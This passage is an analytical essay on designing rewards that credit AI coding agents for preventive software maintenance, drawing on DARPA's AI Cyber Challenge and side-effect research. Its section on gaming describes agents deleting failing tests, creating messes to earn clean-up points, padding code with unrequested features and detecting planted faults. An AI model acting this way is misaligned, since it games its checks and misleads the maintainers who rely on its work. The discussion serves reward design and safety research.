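Preventive upkeep has no failing test to start from. DARPA, the US military's research agency, worked around this for security in its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and teams built automated systems to find and repair the flaws.

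Under AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a system in the final earned up to 2 points for proving a flaw by supplying an input that crashed the program, and up to 6 for a patch that removed the flaw. Both scores fell as the deadline approached, by up to half. Correctly matching the patch to the flaw added a bonus of half the two scores combined. Finding, patching and matching a flaw at the very start was therefore worth 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, six times as much as finding it alone.

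A patch had to pass the program's functionality tests and stop every known crash from the same flaw, including those that rival teams had found. That made it risky to block one particular input and leave the cause in place. The organisers also multiplied each score by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. This is lenient at first. A system with half its submissions wrong kept 94 percent of its points, and one with three quarters wrong kept 68 percent.

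According to DARPA, the teams' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied 11 patches for flaws of this kind. So repair can keep up fairly well with discovery in a contest that rewards both. But no comparison group earned points for discovery alone, so we can't tell how much the scoring influenced the teams. The points also didn't depend on whether a patch was easy to maintain.

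Developers could use the same method for other kinds of preventive upkeep. For example, they could give a training project an order counter that will overflow at the millionth order, not mention it to the agent, and later run the program with a million orders. However, an agent might learn to look for signs that a fault was planted instead of looking for faults in general. The contest's rules banned teams from searching for signs of the organisers' authorship. Developers cannot rely on such a ban in training, so they would have to make planted faults look like ordinary ones, or use real faults that people discovered late.

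### Why avoiding side effects is not enough

A simpler objective would have an agent do its task and otherwise leave everything as it was. AI safety researchers have studied this idea for years under the name of side effects. In their standard example, a robot should not break a vase on its way across a room. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × d

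Here, d measures how far the current state of the world is from some baseline, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. An agent will walk around the vase if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the value of the time saved, but it can still break eggs if the task is to make an omelette.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested several baselines on small grid worlds. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because an eaten dish would be a permanent change. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to break, since it would have broken anyway.

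Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, proposed something much closer to F. Their agent earns extra reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks, so it has a reason not to break a vase that somebody may later want to put flowers in. To stop the agent from taking the customer's food, the reward counts only future tasks that would still be possible if the agent did nothing. This makes the agent indifferent to anything that would be lost without its intervention.

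Preventive upkeep mostly protects things that would be lost if nobody acted. If an outside package will stop working next year, doing nothing leads to a broken shop, so an agent with this reward gains nothing by replacing the package. It avoids making a system worse but may let it decay. The equivalent of this reward in the illustrative formula would be to count F only up to F0. Patch A would still score 0.75, but B would drop from 1.04 to 1, and C would get nothing for its repair.

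Removing the limit brings back the sushi problem. An agent rewarded for keeping every option open might resist when its owners want to shut down an old service. Krakovna and colleagues define the baseline as what happens by default, whether or not that is good, and leave open how to choose it in practice. For upkeep, someone has to specify which losses are unwanted, because a decaying payment system and a service due to be retired can look the same in the code.

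Owners could express this through the later tasks that F is based on. If they expect to keep the payment system and drop the gift-card service, they would include many tasks on payments and none on gift cards. An agent would then get credit for maintaining the payment system, and for removing the gift-card service if that made the rest easier to change. The people a system affects may want something different from its owners, and a list of tasks doesn't settle whose wishes should count.

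Side-effect penalties are still useful for protecting what works. But the experiments used tiny simulated worlds, and Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans concluded in a 2021 review, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, that important problems remained unsolved.

### How an agent could game the reward

An agent that got points for each refactoring would refactor code that didn't need it. Basing the reward on F is safer, because pointless restructuring doesn't make later tasks easier and so wouldn't raise the reward. But it wouldn't lower the reward either, and maintainers would still have to review it. A small penalty for each changed line could discourage such restructuring. At 0.001 points a line, patch C would be worthwhile if it changed fewer than 300 lines, while a 400-line restructuring that raised F by only 0.02 would lose 0.36 points overall. The penalty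 should probably be lower for deleted lines, or the agent will leave dead code in place.

An agent working through a series of tasks could also make a mess to earn points for cleaning it up. The formula prevents this as long as it counts losses as well as gains. The agent loses 0.20 points by lowering F from 0.60 to 0.50 and earns 0.20 by raising it back, so it gains nothing overall. But if developers rewarded clean-ups and ignored the damage, perhaps because negative rewards made training unstable, the agent could gain 0.20 points each time it repeated the cycle.

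It would be harder to prevent an agent from guessing the later tasks. If they are mostly requests for features, the agent can raise F by building those features in advance. It would then earn its reward for upkeep by doing unrequested new work. Developers could hide the later tasks, vary them widely and include removals and updates. They should also run the earlier tests from a copy that the agent can't edit, since the agent could otherwise keep B at zero by deleting any test that fails.

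F may also reward code that suits agents better than people. If the same model does all the later work, the first agent could clutter the code with notes that help only that model. Using several models would reduce this risk, but only people can tell whether people find the code easy to change. Their judgments can differ a lot from automatic ones. In a study that Kadam cites, human reviewers rejected 55 percent of the revisions that had satisfied an automatic code checker. Developers could have maintainers attempt a small sample of the later tasks to check whether patches with a high F also save people time.

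### If rewriting becomes cheap

An objective that values upkeep would be less worthwhile if agents could soon replace an awkward program as easily as change it. If an agent could write a new version in an afternoon, there would be less reason to keep the old code maintainable.

The case for a rewrite depends on how long it takes relative to ordinary changes. Suppose a bad structure adds an hour to every change, and a rewrite takes 30 hours. After 30 changes, the rewrite has saved as much time as it took. If agents do both kinds of work ten times faster, the bad structure adds six minutes to each change and the rewrite takes three hours, so recovering the time still takes 30 changes. Rewriting becomes more attractive only if it speeds up more than ordinary changes do. That may well happen, since rewrites suit automatic testing, but faster coding alone doesn't guarantee it.

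In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, Shore argues the opposite, that upkeep matters more when code is faster to produce. A team's maintenance work depends on how much code it writes and how much upkeep each piece needs. If an agent doubles the team's output and each piece needs as much upkeep as before, the maintenance work doubles. If each piece also needs twice the upkeep, the work quadruples. To keep the work constant when output doubles, each piece must need half the upkeep.

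Shore illustrates this with a model of a team that starts using an agent after three years. In the model, each month of writing code leads to 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in every year after that. Without an agent, maintenance takes up half the team's time after 31 months. An agent that doubles output gives a large boost at first, but productivity falls back to its earlier level after 19 months, or after 5 months if the code needs twice the upkeep. If the team then gives up the agent, it loses the speed but still has to maintain the extra code, so it ends up worse off than if it had never used one.

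The maintenance figures are Shore's guess at what 50 developers might say, so the number of months means little. The argument is sound, but the rule is stricter than many projects need. A team whose product will last only a year could benefit from the fast start and never face the full maintenance burden. The rule also assumes that people keep doing maintenance at their old speed. Shore mentions at the end that AI could make maintenance more productive, even if the code is no easier to maintain. An agent that doubled the speed of both writing and upkeep would leave the maintenance burden unchanged. Bug fixes increased at the firm that set out to double its output, which gives some support to Shore's suggestion, though the firm's gains in older code were small.

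Shore lists rewriting from scratch as one way teams hide high maintenance costs. The new version also needs upkeep, and it can lose things people depended on, as some of the rebuilt functions in CodeThread did. An agent that rewrites a whole program has many more chances to lose them.

A safe rewrite depends on good tests, an accurate description of what the program does and a record of what its users rely on. If rewriting does come to take little effort, maintaining these will matter more and tidy code will matter less. Developers could allow for this by including some complete rewrites among the later tasks that F is based on. An agent would then earn more reward for leaving behind a test that catches a lost feature than for tidying a function that the next agent will throw away.
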